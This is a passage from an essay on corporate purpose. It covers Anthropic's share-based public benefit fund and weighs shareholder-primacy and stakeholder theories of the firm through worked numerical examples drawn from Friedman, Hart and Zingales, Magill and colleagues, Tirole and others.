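If each step requires a 50 per cent rise from the step before, the company reaches step n when its value is 1.5ⁿ times the baseline, and the fund's stake can then be at most 5 + 2n per cent. A tenfold rise gives five steps and a stake of up to 15 per cent, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. A thousandfold rise would bring the maximum to only 39 per cent. Anthropic's wording could also mean that each step is half of the original baseline. A tenfold rise would then give eighteen steps and a maximum of 41 per cent, but at about 25 times the baseline the fund would be due more than the whole company, so Anthropic probably intended the compounding version.

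Investors still gain under the plan. If the company is worth 100 at the baseline, the fund owns 5 and everyone else owns 95. If its value rises to 1,000 and the board grants every step, the fund owns 150 and the others own 850, about nine times as much as before.

Unlike the Windfall Clause, the steps leave the other shareholders slightly worse off until the company grows further. Just before the first step, when the company is worth almost 150, their 95 per cent is worth nearly 142.5. Just after it, their share falls to 93 per cent, worth 139.5, and the company has to grow by another 2 per cent to make up the loss. The loss is too small to make them want the company to stop growing, but it gives them a reason to prefer that the board not add the shares. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the additions are discretionary, and that Anthropic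 has not said whether the fund's stake has a ceiling.

According to Sultan and Shah, the fund and other commitments would together dedicate roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. The other commitments include a promise by the seven founders to give away 80 per cent of their equity. WFTV values the promised shares at $112 billion at the offering price, which would leave the founders with about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Because their promise is also a percentage, what they keep will grow if the share price rises.

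Anthropic owns its fund, a limited liability company, outright, whereas the OpenAI Foundation formally controls OpenAI. The fund's shares will carry no votes, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Outsiders receive nothing until the fund gives away money or shares, because until then their value stays inside a company that Anthropic owns.

Anthropic says it chose this form so the fund could switch between different kinds of giving. Unlike an American private foundation, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. "The trade-off is that decision-making stays with the company and transparency ..." Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profit organisations at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. If the fund's managers expect the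 shares to keep rising, they will face the same temptation as the charity trustees to delay giving, and no minimum payout will force them to start.

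## The case for running the firm for its shareholders

If investors' returns are capped, somebody has to decide who gets the profit above the cap. Defenders of shareholder primacy think managers shouldn't make that decision. They want managers to make the company as valuable as possible and pass the gains to its shareholders, who can then give away as much of the money as they like.

### Friedman's argument and its condition

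Friedman started from the premise that an executive is an employee whom the owners hire to run the business as they wish. He assumed that owners generally want to make money, but he allowed that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, in which case the manager's job would be to provide that service. His principle is therefore that managers should do what the owners want, which means pursuing profit only if the owners want it.

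Friedman argued that an executive who pursues a social aim other than profit is levying a tax. If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices or from workers through lower wages. He decides who pays, how much they pay and how the money is spent, although no one elected him. Friedman also doubted that executives would do this well. For example, an executive might hold down his prices to fight inflation, but his customers could spend the savings on something else. Friedman thought a sole proprietor was free to pursue social aims because she would be spending her own money.

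As Elrick and Thies note, the famous claim that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits was a headline. Friedman's full sentence added that a business must stay within the rules of the game, by which he meant open and free competition without deception or fraud.

The case depends heavily on the rules the firm operates under. Suppose the firm that sells q units at 100 − q dollars each, with costs of $20 a unit, also does $30 of harm per unit to people who neither work for it nor buy from it. At 40 units it earns $1,600 and does $1,200 of harm. If the law charges it $30 a unit, its cost rises to $50 a unit and it stops at 25 units, even if its managers never consider the harm. Without the charge, managers who maximise profit stay at 40 units, and the last 15 add $225 to profit and $450 to the harm.

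In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) doubt that governments can be relied on to set such charges. Some rules are also hard to write, such as one requiring companies to treat their workers with dignity. Friedman mentioned "ethical custom" alongside the law but did not explain what it covers. If custom forbids doing $450 of harm for a gain of $225, managers following Friedman's rule should stop at 25 units too. They would then have to make the kind of moral judgement he did not want them to make.

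### Why shareholders, and why one objective

Friedman assumed that shareholders own the company and so may direct it. Their residual claim is another reason to put them in charge. Because shareholders are paid last, they gain all of any extra $1 million a plan brings in, provided the company's other bills stay the same, and they bear the whole loss if a manager wastes $1 million. They therefore have the strongest reason to make sure managers use every dollar well.

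If everyone else the firm affects has a contract at least as good as they could get elsewhere, a larger profit makes the shareholders better off and nobody worse off. But contracts do not always protect people this well. A worker may have spent ten years learning skills that only one company needs, and the people who fish downstream of a paper mill have no contract with it.

Shareholders also have to make sure that managers work for them. *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling* (Edmans, 2021) describes *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) as the most cited academic business article of all time. *Theory of the Firm* analysed what happens when managers do not work for shareholders. For example, a founder might want a grander office that would cost her company $100,000 and is worth $60,000 to her. While she owns the whole company, she does without. If she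 sells half the shares and stays on as manager, the office costs her only $50,000, so she orders it, although its full cost is $40,000 more than it is worth to anyone.

Jensen and Meckling called losses of this kind the residual loss. They defined agency costs as the sum of the residual loss, what owners spend on watching the manager, and what the manager spends on assuring them she will behave. They thought the most important conflict probably concerns effort. A manager who will receive only part of the gain has less reason to look for profitable new ventures.

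In their model, the founder pays for the office herself, because investors expect her to order it and so offer less for her shares. She therefore has her own reasons to accept audits and other limits on her spending. This helps to explain why people buy shares in companies they cannot supervise.

Jensen and Meckling's analysis does not show that managers should serve shareholders in particular. They said the same problem arises in universities, co-operatives and government departments, where managers answer to people other than shareholders. They called it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be, because a firm is a web of contracts among people with conflicting aims. They also assumed that outside shareholders care about a company only for its effect on their wealth.

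Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with changing how American business operates. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, first published in 2001, Jensen defended maximising value as the company's goal. He accepted that managers have to attend to everyone who deals with the company, but argued that they need a single criterion for trading one group's interests against another's, and he chose the company's long-run market value. He called the combination "enlightened value maximization".

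Without such a criterion, nobody can tell whether a manager has done well. Suppose a company's directors ask for both high profit and high employment. One plan would earn $10 million and employ 900 people, while another would earn $8 million and employ 1,000. The manager can defend either choice, and can switch defences when it suits her. Setting a minimum for each goal, as Simon's job-seeker did, does not help if both plans meet both minimums.

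The directors could solve this problem by deciding how much a job is worth. If they value each job at more than $20,000 a year, the second plan is better. They then have a single objective again, but it is not market value. Jensen's logic therefore supports having a single objective, but does not settle which one. Market value has the practical advantage that outsiders can observe it, whereas directors who set their own value on a job can change it afterwards.

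### When all shareholders agree

A company's shareholders may include a retired couple who need money now and a young worker who will not need it for decades. Despite these differences, every shareholder will want the company to maximise its market value if people can trade money between any two dates and any two circumstances, and if the company is too small to affect prices. Economists call this result Fisher separation, after the economist Irving Fisher.

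Suppose a project costs $100 million now and returns $110 million in a year, and the interest rate is 8 per cent. A shareholder with 1 per cent of the company can have $1 million now if the directors pay out the money, or $1.1 million next year if they invest it. If she wants to spend the money now, she is better off if they invest it, because she can borrow against the $1.1 million and spend about $1,018,500 today. If she wants to save it, she still prefers the project, because lending out the $1 million herself would give her only $1,080,000 next year. If the project returned only $107 million, she would oppose it in either case. The directors can therefore decide by comparing the project's return with the interest rate, without knowing when their shareholders want to spend their money.

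Shareholders no longer agree if they face different prices. If the shareholder who wants to spend now must pay 15 per cent to borrow, her $1.1 million is worth about $957,000 today, so she would rather have the $1 million. The saver still wants the project. Neither is mistaken, and the directors cannot satisfy both.

Uncertainty creates the same problem when some markets do not exist. Suppose one plan would earn a company $12 million in a wet year and $8 million in a dry one, and another plan would do the reverse. One shareholder is a farmer, who needs money most in dry years and would pay 60 cents today for the promise of a dollar in a dry year, but only 30 cents for a dollar in a wet one. Another owns a seaside hotel and has the opposite needs.

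| Value today of the company's profit | Better in wet years | Better in dry years |
|---|---|---|
| To the farmer | $8.4 million | $9.6 million |
| To the hotel owner | $9.6 million | $8.4 million |
| At market prices of 40 cents (wet) and 50 cents (dry) | $8.8 million | $9.2 million |

The last row shows what would happen if people could buy and sell such promises. Both shareholders would then support the dry-year plan, and the hotel owner would sell her dry-year money to buy wet-year money. Markets are incomplete when people cannot make some of these trades, and then no market price shows which plan is more valuable.

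The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that a company in this position average its shareholders' valuations, weighted by their holdings. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed a similar rule in 1979, but used the holdings people start with instead of those they end up with. If the farmer has 60 per cent of the shares and the hotel owner 40, Drèze's average makes a wet-year dollar worth 42 cents and a dry-year dollar 48 cents. Under his rule, the company should therefore choose the dry-year plan, even though the hotel owner still prefers the other one.

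Shareholders can also disagree about what a company with market power should do. In Hart and Zingales's example, a General Motors shareholder who also buys its cars may want lower prices even if they reduce profit. A shareholder who works there may want higher wages. If the customers of the firm in the earlier example owned all of it, they would ignore the harm and want 80 units, because they would themselves be paying any profit made by charging more than $20.

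A large company's best plan can depend on the unit in which it measures profit. Suppose one plan earns $100 million and leaves the price of a loaf of bread at $2, while another earns $110 million but raises the price to $2.50. The second plan earns more dollars, but its profit would buy only 44 million loaves, compared with 50 million under the first. A company too small to affect the price of bread would rank its plans the same way in either unit. If a company can affect the price, someone has to choose a unit before it can maximise profit, and shareholders who buy different things will want different units.

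### When shareholders want less profit

Everyone in these examples cares only about what she can buy. Hart and Zingales drop that assumption. People buy electric cars and free-range chicken even when cheaper goods would serve them just as well. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would not want a company she owns to do the same. Nobody would object if a company's sole owner told her directors to give up some profit for this reason, and Hart and Zingales see no reason to treat a company with many owners differently. *The New Corporate Governance* adds that shareholders have pressed companies to act in ways that may reduce the companies' market value, which is hard to explain if market value is all shareholders want.

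Friedman would answer that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. This works for charity, because a dollar does as much good whether it comes from the company or from a shareholder. It works less well when the company does harm while making the money. The paper mill earns $12 million without a filter and $9 million with one, and the filter prevents $5 million of damage. If shareholders could clean the river themselves for $2 million, they should leave out the filter, take the extra $3 million and pay for the cleaning. If cleaning would cost $8 million, the filter protects the river for less. Hart and Zingales's own example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more by having Walmart stop selling the magazines than by spending their dividends on gun control.

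Let λ be the weight a shareholder puts on a dollar of harm to others, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she minds it as much as losing a dollar of profit. She wants the filter if 5λ is more than 3, that is, if λ is above 0.6. In the example where each unit does $30 of harm, she wants the output that makes

80q − q² − 30λq

as large as possible, which is q = 40 − 15λ.

| Weight on harm (λ) | Output | Profit | Harm |
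|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| ½ | 32.5 | $1,543.75 | $975 |
| 1 | 25 | $1,375 | $750 |

Owners who count each dollar of harm as half a dollar of lost profit give up less than 4 per cent of the profit and prevent nearly a fifth of the harm. The first cuts in output cost little because profit hardly changes near its maximum. Cutting output from 40 units to 39 costs the owners $1 and prevents $30 of harm, so any owner who gives harm a weight above one-thirtieth should want it. Where harm rises with output, shareholders do not need to be very generous to want something other than maximum profit. They are still choosing an optimum, however, and have not decided that some amount of profit is enough.

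### How a clean company can turn dirty

A company may pursue maximum profit even if most of its shareholders would vote against it. Suppose the paper mill will run for one more year and has a million shares, so a share is worth $9 with the filter and $12 without. Most shareholders want the filter and the directors plan to install it, so the shares trade at $9. A bidder who cares only about money offers $10.50 for every share. She announces that if she gains control, she will leave out the filter and make any remaining shareholders sell to her at $10.

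A shareholder with 100 shares knows that her decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, she gets $10.50 a share by selling and $10 by refusing. If it fails, she still gets $10.50 by selling, and can buy her shares back for $9. Selling is better in both cases, so everyone sells. The bidder makes $1.50 a share, and the mill does $5 million of damage that most of its former owners would have voted to prevent. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. They mention a related case in which a bidder profits by breaking unwritten promises that earlier managers made to employees.

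No comparable force counteracts the drift. Someone who wanted to clean up a mill without a filter would have to pay $12 million for the mill, which would be worth $9 million once she had installed a filter. Anyone who cares about the river would prefer that somebody else take the loss. Hart and Zingales also assume that people mind harm only when they feel responsible for the decision that causes it. On that assumption, an outsider has no reason to buy the mill and become responsible for it.

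Hart and Zingales test this assumption by considering shareholders with other moral views. Shareholders who felt as guilty about harm they failed to stop as about harm they caused would sometimes buy a dirty company to clean it up, but only if they already held a large stake. Shareholders who acted only as they would want everyone to act would refuse the bid for the clean mill. Such people would also never sell an overpriced car or shirk at work, so Hart and Zingales do not think economists can safely assume most shareholders behave this way.

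Takeovers of this kind are much harder now because American courts have restricted two-price offers and most bidders must win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value.

Competition for customers can reduce the profit that owners give up by refusing to use a harmful method. Suppose a small firm can make 100 units at $10 each with a dirty method or at $15 with a clean one. At a market price of $20, choosing the clean method costs the owners $500 of profit. If dirty rivals push the price down to $12, the dirty method earns the owners $200, so shutting down instead costs them only that much. Hart and Zingales warn that this argument leaves out the jobs that would disappear. Where only two firms compete, the dirty one may also take over the clean one's customers and do more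 damage than before.

### Voting compared with selling

Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on broad questions of policy. If shareholders care only about profit, they will reject any proposal that reduces it, so asking them would have no downside, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*. A vote would also partly address Friedman's worry, because managers could not choose a social aim on their own.

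Investors who dislike what a company does more often think of selling its shares than of voting them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two methods in a model where each firm can pay a fixed cost to stop polluting. Selling works only by lowering the share price. It would have to lower the dirty mill's share price by more than $3 before managers who want the highest price would install the filter. But as the price falls, investors who do not mind pollution buy the shares and push the price back up, which leaves the mill owned by the people who care least about the river.

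Voting works much better in the model if most shareholders care even slightly about others. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate why with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned the toxic substance PFOA instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost about $19 million, and the pollution did about $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20 per cent of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. The family would have preferred to pollute if it valued a dollar of harm to other people at less than about 1 cent of its own money. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

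If DuPont burned the waste, an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would lose about 19 cents, while other people would gain $331 million after paying their share of the cost. She would vote for burning even if she cared only very slightly about others. On this account, small investors with many holdings protect the public better than a large shareholder with a great deal to lose.

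The result depends on how a small shareholder thinks about her vote. Broccardo and colleagues assume that she votes as if her vote will decide the matter, and so considers all the harm. Hart and Zingales assumed in their 2017 paper that someone with a millionth of the shares feels responsible for only a millionth of the harm. Under that assumption, the Bronfmans and the small investor face the same test, whether 350λ exceeds 19, so both would need a weight of at least 5 per cent. The vote would probably still go against polluting in a case as lopsided as DuPont's, but in closer cases the two assumptions can give opposite results.

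Voters can also support too much cleaning up or too little. If they count the pollution but ignore what cleaning up costs other shareholders, they will vote for measures that cost more than they are worth. If a fund asks its investors to decide about hundreds of companies at once, the cost is no longer 19 cents, and some may begin to put their own savings first. Selling shares may also push a firm to clean up when the cost exceeds the harm. Broccardo and colleagues find selling more effective than voting only if most investors are completely selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing.

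### Investors who own the whole market

An investor who owns shares in every company may object to some harms out of self-interest. If the paper mill's shareholders also own the fisheries downstream, the mill's extra $3 million of profit costs them $5 million elsewhere, so they should want the filter. In the other example, suppose half of the $30 of harm falls on companies that the same investors own. Each unit then costs them $15 in other holdings, so they want the firm to stop at 32.5 units, just as they would if they gave the harm half weight out of concern for others. Scholars call such investors universal owners. The argument has become more important as index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, have grown.

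By the same reasoning, these investors have a motive to suppress competition. The three identical firms described earlier earned $400 less between them than a single firm would have, because together they produced more. Someone who owns all three wants them to behave like the single firm. Hart and Zingales point out that managers who serve such owners might raise prices without agreeing to do so, which would leave competition authorities nothing to prosecute. So although owners of the whole market take into account the harm that companies do to each other, they profit from some of the harm that companies do to customers.

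### Who votes, whose morals, and who has no vote

Even if shareholders should decide, many do not cast their own votes. Hart and Zingales report that American households held 80 per cent of listed shares when Friedman wrote but 27 per cent by the time of their paper, when institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 60 per cent. A fund manager who is not told what his investors want can either consider only money or guess at their values and risk imposing his own. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds poll their members, or that investors choose among funds with declared voting policies. People who must belong to a particular pension scheme cannot choose their fund, so they would need a vote inside it.

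Shares are also distributed far less equally than votes in an election. A shareholder with a thousand times as many shares as another has a thousand times as many votes on how much pollution is acceptable.

Friedman anticipated the idea of consulting shareholders and rejected it. Activists had recently been pressing General Motors to accept wider responsibilities, and he described such campaigns as attempts by some shareholders to make others contribute against their will. In the mill's case, an investor who bought 10,000 shares at $12 would lose $30,000 when the majority voted for the filter. She could sell her shares, but only at $9. His objection is much weaker if the company announced from the start that shareholders would vote on such questions, because buyers would then have expected the filter and paid $9. The objection also applies when a majority votes for pollution, since the minority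 then own a company that does something they think is wrong.

Some disagreements are easier to settle by voting than others. Suppose three shareholders with equal holdings give the $30 of harm weights of 0, ½ and 1, and so want 40, 32.5 and 25 units. A majority prefers 32.5 to either of the other outputs, so the vote has a clear winner. But suppose they have to choose between spending $3 million on a filter, on higher wages or on a dividend, and rank the options like this:

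| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder A | Filter | Wages | Dividend |
| Shareholder B | Wages | Dividend | Filter |
| Shareholder C | Dividend | Filter | Wages |

Two of the three prefer the filter to wages, two prefer wages to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to the filter. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Hart and Zingales call this a more serious concern than the cost of holding votes. They accept that if shareholders' moral views differ enough, maximising market value might be the best rule available, but they do not think anyone has shown that this is so.

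The people who suffer the $30 of harm from each unit may own no shares. Their protection then depends on how much the owners care about them. If shareholders who give the harm no weight hold most of the votes, the firm stops at 40 units and the victims bear $1,200 of harm. Even if the owners give it full weight, the victims still bear $750 of harm and receive no compensation.

Owners who care about the victims may still ignore their customers. A customer who would have paid $75 and pays $60 is $15 better off. Across all customers, these gains are about $800 at 40 units and $310 at 25, where the price is $75. Adding the owners' profit and subtracting the harm gives a total of about $1,200 at 40 units and $940 at 25. By this measure, owners who weigh the harm fully but ignore their customers do worse than owners who care only about profit. None of the three shareholders would vote for 50 units,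 the output with the highest total, where the $50 price equals the $20 cost of making a unit plus the $30 of harm it does.

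## The case for running the firm for all its stakeholders

Shareholders who care about the harm their company does may still ignore what its customers save and what its workers earn. Supporters of the stakeholder view want directors to count these gains too. Many managers outside the English-speaking countries have long agreed. *Stakeholder Capitalism, Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (Allen, Carletti and Marquez, 2009) cites a survey published in 1995 in which 97 per cent of senior managers in Japan, 83 per cent in Germany and 78 per cent in France said that a company exists for all its stakeholders. In the United States and Britain, more than 70 per cent said that shareholders should come first.

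### Three versions of the view

The stakeholder view has several versions, which can lead to different decisions. Suppose safer machines would cost a factory $1 million a year and prevent several serious injuries.

R. Edward Freeman, a philosopher who teaches management, made the word "stakeholder" popular with a 1984 book on business strategy. Readers often take him to mean that a company becomes more valuable in the long run if its managers look after workers, customers and suppliers. This probably leaves out part of his view, because he denied that managers can separate business decisions from ethical ones. On this reading, the factory should buy the machines if fewer injuries would save it more than $1 million a year, but its managers have no reason to buy them if the saving is only $400,000. Jensen's "enlightened value maximization" leads to the same decisions.

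Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston argued in 1995 that stakeholders' interests matter for their own sake, whether or not serving them is profitable. On this view, the factory might have to buy the machines even though it would lose $600,000 a year. But managers cannot tell from this principle how large a loss would be too large, or what to do when two groups with good claims want different things.

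Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout started from the investments that people make in a company and cannot take elsewhere. An engineer may spend three years learning a system that only one company uses, while an investor pays for machinery that has little resale value. Each is then vulnerable to the other. If they fix their shares of the profit in advance, each may slack off and still collect their share. If they leave the division until later, they may waste the profit fighting over it. Blair and Stout argued that they do better to hand control to a board of directors that mediates between them. They also pointed out that shareholders are not the only people with a residual claim, since the engineer may earn more in good years and lose her job in bad ones. Their argument covers people who have put something at risk in the company, but not neighbours who are affected only by its pollution.

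Colin Mayer, who teaches finance at Oxford, asks what a company is for before asking whom it serves. He holds that business exists to solve the problems of people and the planet profitably, and should not profit from causing problems. He would also make companies deduct from their profits the cost of repairing the damage they do. The paper mill would then report more profit with a filter than without one. Directors can use a purpose to decide which business to be in, but they often still have to choose between workers and customers who both help to achieve it.

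### What a profit-maximising firm leaves out

*A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) makes the most developed formal case for the stakeholder view. Its first example is a desert town with a single seller of fresh produce. The heat sometimes spoils the produce, and the seller can make this less likely by spending more on refrigeration.

Suppose the seller has already paid for 50 crates a day, and can sell q crates at 100 − q dollars each. On a normal day he takes in $2,500. His customers gain about $1,250, because most of them would have paid more than the $50 price. A better refrigerator would cost $300 a day and save the produce on one more day in ten. He does not buy it, because it would bring him only $250 a day on average. But it would be worth $375 a day to him and his customers together, so the town is $75 a day worse off without it.

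More generally, let c(x) be the daily cost of keeping the produce fresh on a fraction x of days, R the seller's revenue on a normal day and S the customers' gain. The seller does best where

c′(x) = R,

and the town does best where

c′(x) = R + S.

Here c′(x) is the rate at which cost rises with x. Because each improvement costs more than the one before, the seller stops too soon.

In the full model, a firm can spend money to raise the chance that its technology works well, and it is large enough that its success or failure changes the price of its product and the wages it pays. Magill and colleagues assume that everyone within each group is alike, that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody, and that the firm has diminishing returns. They also assume that the government cannot tell spending on prevention from ordinary costs, so it cannot subsidise prevention.

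They prove that a profit-maximising firm spends too little, even if it does not use its market power to raise prices. Better technology does not always help the workers, because the firm may need fewer of them, but the customers always gain more than the workers lose.

If the managers instead maximise

profit + customers' gain + workers' gain,

they spend the right amount on prevention. They also stop holding back output to keep the price up. In the earlier example, where each unit costs $20 and the firm sells at 100 − q, they would produce 80 units instead of 40.

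These conclusions change when the firm has rivals. Suppose a trucker brings produce to the desert town whenever the seller's stock spoils, and the trucker and townspeople together gain $1,000 on each of those days. Spoilage then costs the town $2,750 a day instead of $3,750, so the refrigerator is worth only $275 a day and the seller should not buy it for $300. But if the seller counts only his own revenue and his customers' gain from buying from him, he still values the refrigerator at $375 and buys it.

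Magill and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a stakeholder firm with rivals spends too much on avoiding failure. They also prove that, under a condition on how rivals respond, society is better off if the firm gives its customers and workers slightly less than full weight. In the example, the right weight on the customers' gain is one-fifth, since $2,500 plus a fifth of $1,250 is $2,750. The seller would need to know about the trucker to work this out. A lower weight also gives a firm with market power more reason to raise its prices.

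### Which stakeholders count

Allen and colleagues count workers and suppliers as stakeholders but not customers, and reach a less comfortable result. In their model, two firms compete on price over two periods, and a shock to costs or demand in the first period may put either out of business. If a firm fails, its workers have to look for other jobs and its suppliers for other buyers. A firm that takes these losses into account therefore tries harder to survive than one run only for its shareholders.

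If the main danger is high costs, the managers of a stakeholder firm raise prices to leave themselves a margin. A bakery that charges $4.50 a loaf can survive an increase in the price of flour that would ruin one charging $4. When competing firms both raise prices, they compete less fiercely, and their shareholders may end up better off as well. If the main danger is weak demand, the managers cut prices to secure some sales, which makes competition fiercer and reduces the firms' value.

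In the published version of *Stakeholder Governance, Competition, and Firm Value*, Allen, Carletti and Marquez (2015) conclude that stakeholder firms are more valuable than shareholder firms when costs are more uncertain than demand. This suggests that shareholders need not lose when a firm also serves other stakeholders. But customers pay for the gain through higher prices, a loss that managers would count if they followed Magill and colleagues' rule.

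### Setting the weights

Directors can give managers the single criterion that Jensen asked for by weighting each group's interests and adding them up. Suppose option A gives a profit of 10 and a worker benefit of 5, while option B gives 8 of each. If w is the weight on worker benefit, A scores 10 + 5w and B scores 8 + 8w, so B scores higher if w is above two-thirds. Once the directors have fixed w, others can check whether the managers followed it.

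Somebody still has to choose the weight w, and the choice can decide the result. At a weight of 0.6, A wins by 13 to 12.8, but at 0.7, B wins by 13.6 to 13.5. Each additional group needs its own weight.

Magill and colleagues weight everyone equally because they measure every gain in dollars and want the largest total. A dollar for a cleaner therefore counts the same as a dollar for a rich investor, which many people who hold the stakeholder view would reject. Magill and colleagues also say that for an objective to work, directors must identify the groups that count and measure what each gains, and managers must have a reason to pursue the total. So they include only a few groups, and leave harm to people scattered across the economy to governments.

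### Tirole's three obstacles

The economist Jean Tirole shares the aim of making managers take account of everyone they affect. But in *Corporate Governance*, a lecture published in *Econometrica* in 2001, Tirole (2000) identifies three obstacles, which concern measurement, deadlock and finance.

Directors can use the share price to judge how a decision has affected shareholders, but they have no market price for a worker's relationship with her employer, so they cannot easily see how much the decision has helped or hurt her. Managers can exploit this to justify decisions that serve themselves. A manager who wants to run a larger company can say that an acquisition will save a few jobs, and one who buys from his brother-in-law can say that the factory is clean. If the company pays managers for profit alone, they will neglect whatever profit does not measure. If it pays them a flat salary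 to avoid this, they have less reason to work hard for any stakeholder.

Tirole adds that if directors could measure these effects well, they would not need a new objective, because the company could promise to compensate workers for their losses. Suppose it guarantees them a benefit of 8. Managers who choose A must then pay the workers 3, leaving a profit of 7, so even managers who care only about profit choose B. This is a strong reply where good measures exist. But when the measures are rough, as with counts of layoffs, a contract and a weighted objective both work imperfectly, and the argument does not show which works better.

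The second obstacle is that stakeholders who share control may block each other's plans. Tirole compares such a company to a joint venture, in which partners with conflicting interests often distrust each other's proposals. A partner who has not studied a plan may block it just because the other partner likes it. Decisions are faster when one group has sole control, but they favour that group. Tirole notes that some joint ventures work well, so disagreement alone does not rule out sharing control.

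Workers can sometimes block a decision even without a vote. After a change in German law, the chairman of Daimler-Benz tried to limit sick pay. The company reversed the decision a few days later because it needed the workers' co-operation for a restructuring.

Finance is the obstacle that Tirole works out most fully. Suppose a founder has $20 million and a project that costs $100 million. The project will pay $200 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its chance of success is 60 per cent if she works hard and 40 per cent if she does not, but slacking is worth $16 million to her. She will work hard only if she keeps at least $80 million of the proceeds, since a 20-point better chance of $80 million is worth $16 million. In general, the most that investors can expect to receive is

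p × (R − b/Δp),

where p is the chance of success if she works hard, R is the payoff from success, b is the value of slacking to her and Δp is how much slacking reduces the chance of success. Here that comes to 60 per cent of $120 million, or $72 million. She needs $80 million from them, so she cannot raise the money, although the project would return $20 million more than it costs on average.

Suppose also that closing a workshop would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, adding $20 million to the average payoff, but would cost the founder and her staff the equivalent of $25 million. Closing it would do more harm than good. But if investors have the right to close it, they can expect 70 per cent of $120 million, or $84 million, and are willing to fund the project. The founder gives them control because otherwise there would be no project.

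This is a good reason for a new company to give investors control, even when they will use it in ways that hurt others, but a weaker one for an established company that can pay for its own investments. Tirole observes that companies with strong finances give up fewer rights to their investors.

Tirole does not think these obstacles justify a hard line in favour of shareholders. Where shareholders keep control, he looks for ways to protect everyone else from their decisions. Lenders already protect themselves with contracts that limit what the company may do, and they ask for fixed payments and the right to leave early. Workers can be protected by severance pay and by training that is useful elsewhere. He suggests that people in Britain and the United States object less to shareholder control partly because workers there can find new jobs more easily.

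### Who chooses and pays the directors

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, directors might not apply them. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020), a response to the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, argues that directors have little incentive to protect anyone but shareholders. Shareholders elect the directors, and directors' and executives' pay usually depends on the share price. An executive who receives 1 per cent of profit gets 0.10 from option A and 0.08 from option B, however much the workers gain. She has a personal reason to choose A, whatever the company has said about its purpose.

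This is a serious problem for Blair and Stout's theory, in which the board is supposed to mediate between shareholders and everyone else. They thought shareholders in large companies were too scattered to control the directors. That assumption has become less convincing as pension and mutual funds have come to hold most of the shares.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also warn that wider duties could make managers less accountable, and that companies' promises could delay laws that would protect workers and the public. Managers who otherwise obey shareholders could still cite their duties to workers when investors try to replace them, and then do little for the workers once their own jobs are safe.

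### Changing who votes

If directors serve the people who elect them, the natural answer is to let other stakeholders elect some directors. German law gives employees and shareholders equal numbers of seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. The chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a casting vote to prevent deadlock. In Denmark, employees elect a third of the board in companies with more than 35 employees. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider interests beyond those of stockholders, but only stockholders vote, so this corporate form does not by itself answer Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument.

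Magill and colleagues go further, proposing that companies issue tradeable rights to work for them and to buy from them. The price of a worker's right would show how much more a job at the company is worth than the worker's next best option. Managers could then maximise the combined value of these rights and the company's shares, which would partly answer Tirole's complaint about measurement. The rights would also carry votes, so managers could not safely ignore their holders.

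The prices would be accurate only if the holders were much alike. Suppose three workers value their jobs at $2,000, $5,000 and $11,000 more than their next best options. The first worker would sell a right for anything above $2,000, so the price settles at $2,000. The three rights are then worth $6,000 on the market, although the jobs are worth $18,000 to the workers. Managers who followed the market would in effect give these workers' interests one-third of their full weight. Magill and colleagues think some reduction in weight may be useful when firms have rivals, but nothing ensures that it will be the right size.

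If workers and shareholders both have to agree, they may not need to set a weight. Moving from A to B costs shareholders 2 and gives workers 3. If the workers accept 2.5 less in pay in return for B, profit is 10.5 and worker benefit is 5.5, so both groups do better than under A. They could strike the same bargain if shareholders had all the votes. But workers might refuse if they could not check the managers' figures, or if they feared the managers would cut their pay and then choose A anyway. Seats on the board can help by giving workers the figures and a say in whether the company keeps its side of the bargain.

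Votes protect only the people who have them. The families who fish downstream of the paper mill have no seat on its board, and its workers may side with the shareholders if installing a filter would threaten their jobs.

### Why more beneficiaries do not create a limit

Like profit, a weighted sum of interests has no upper limit. If a new option C scores 9 for both profit and workers, it beats B at any positive weight, and an option scoring 10 for both would be better still.

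Taking more people's interests into account can even make a firm expand further, as it does in the earlier example, where the firm goes from 40 units to 80. Shareholders then receive less, but the managers have not decided that the firm is big enough or does enough good.

Directors who want such a limit have to add it separately. They can set a target, such as 8 for shareholders and 8 for workers, then choose B and stop looking for C. They can also cap what shareholders receive. With a cap of 8, shareholders would have no financial reason to prefer A to B.

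Requiring a worker benefit of at least 8 would rule out A but, like the law requiring filters, would set no upper limit on profit.

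## Whether the law lets a company say it has earned enough

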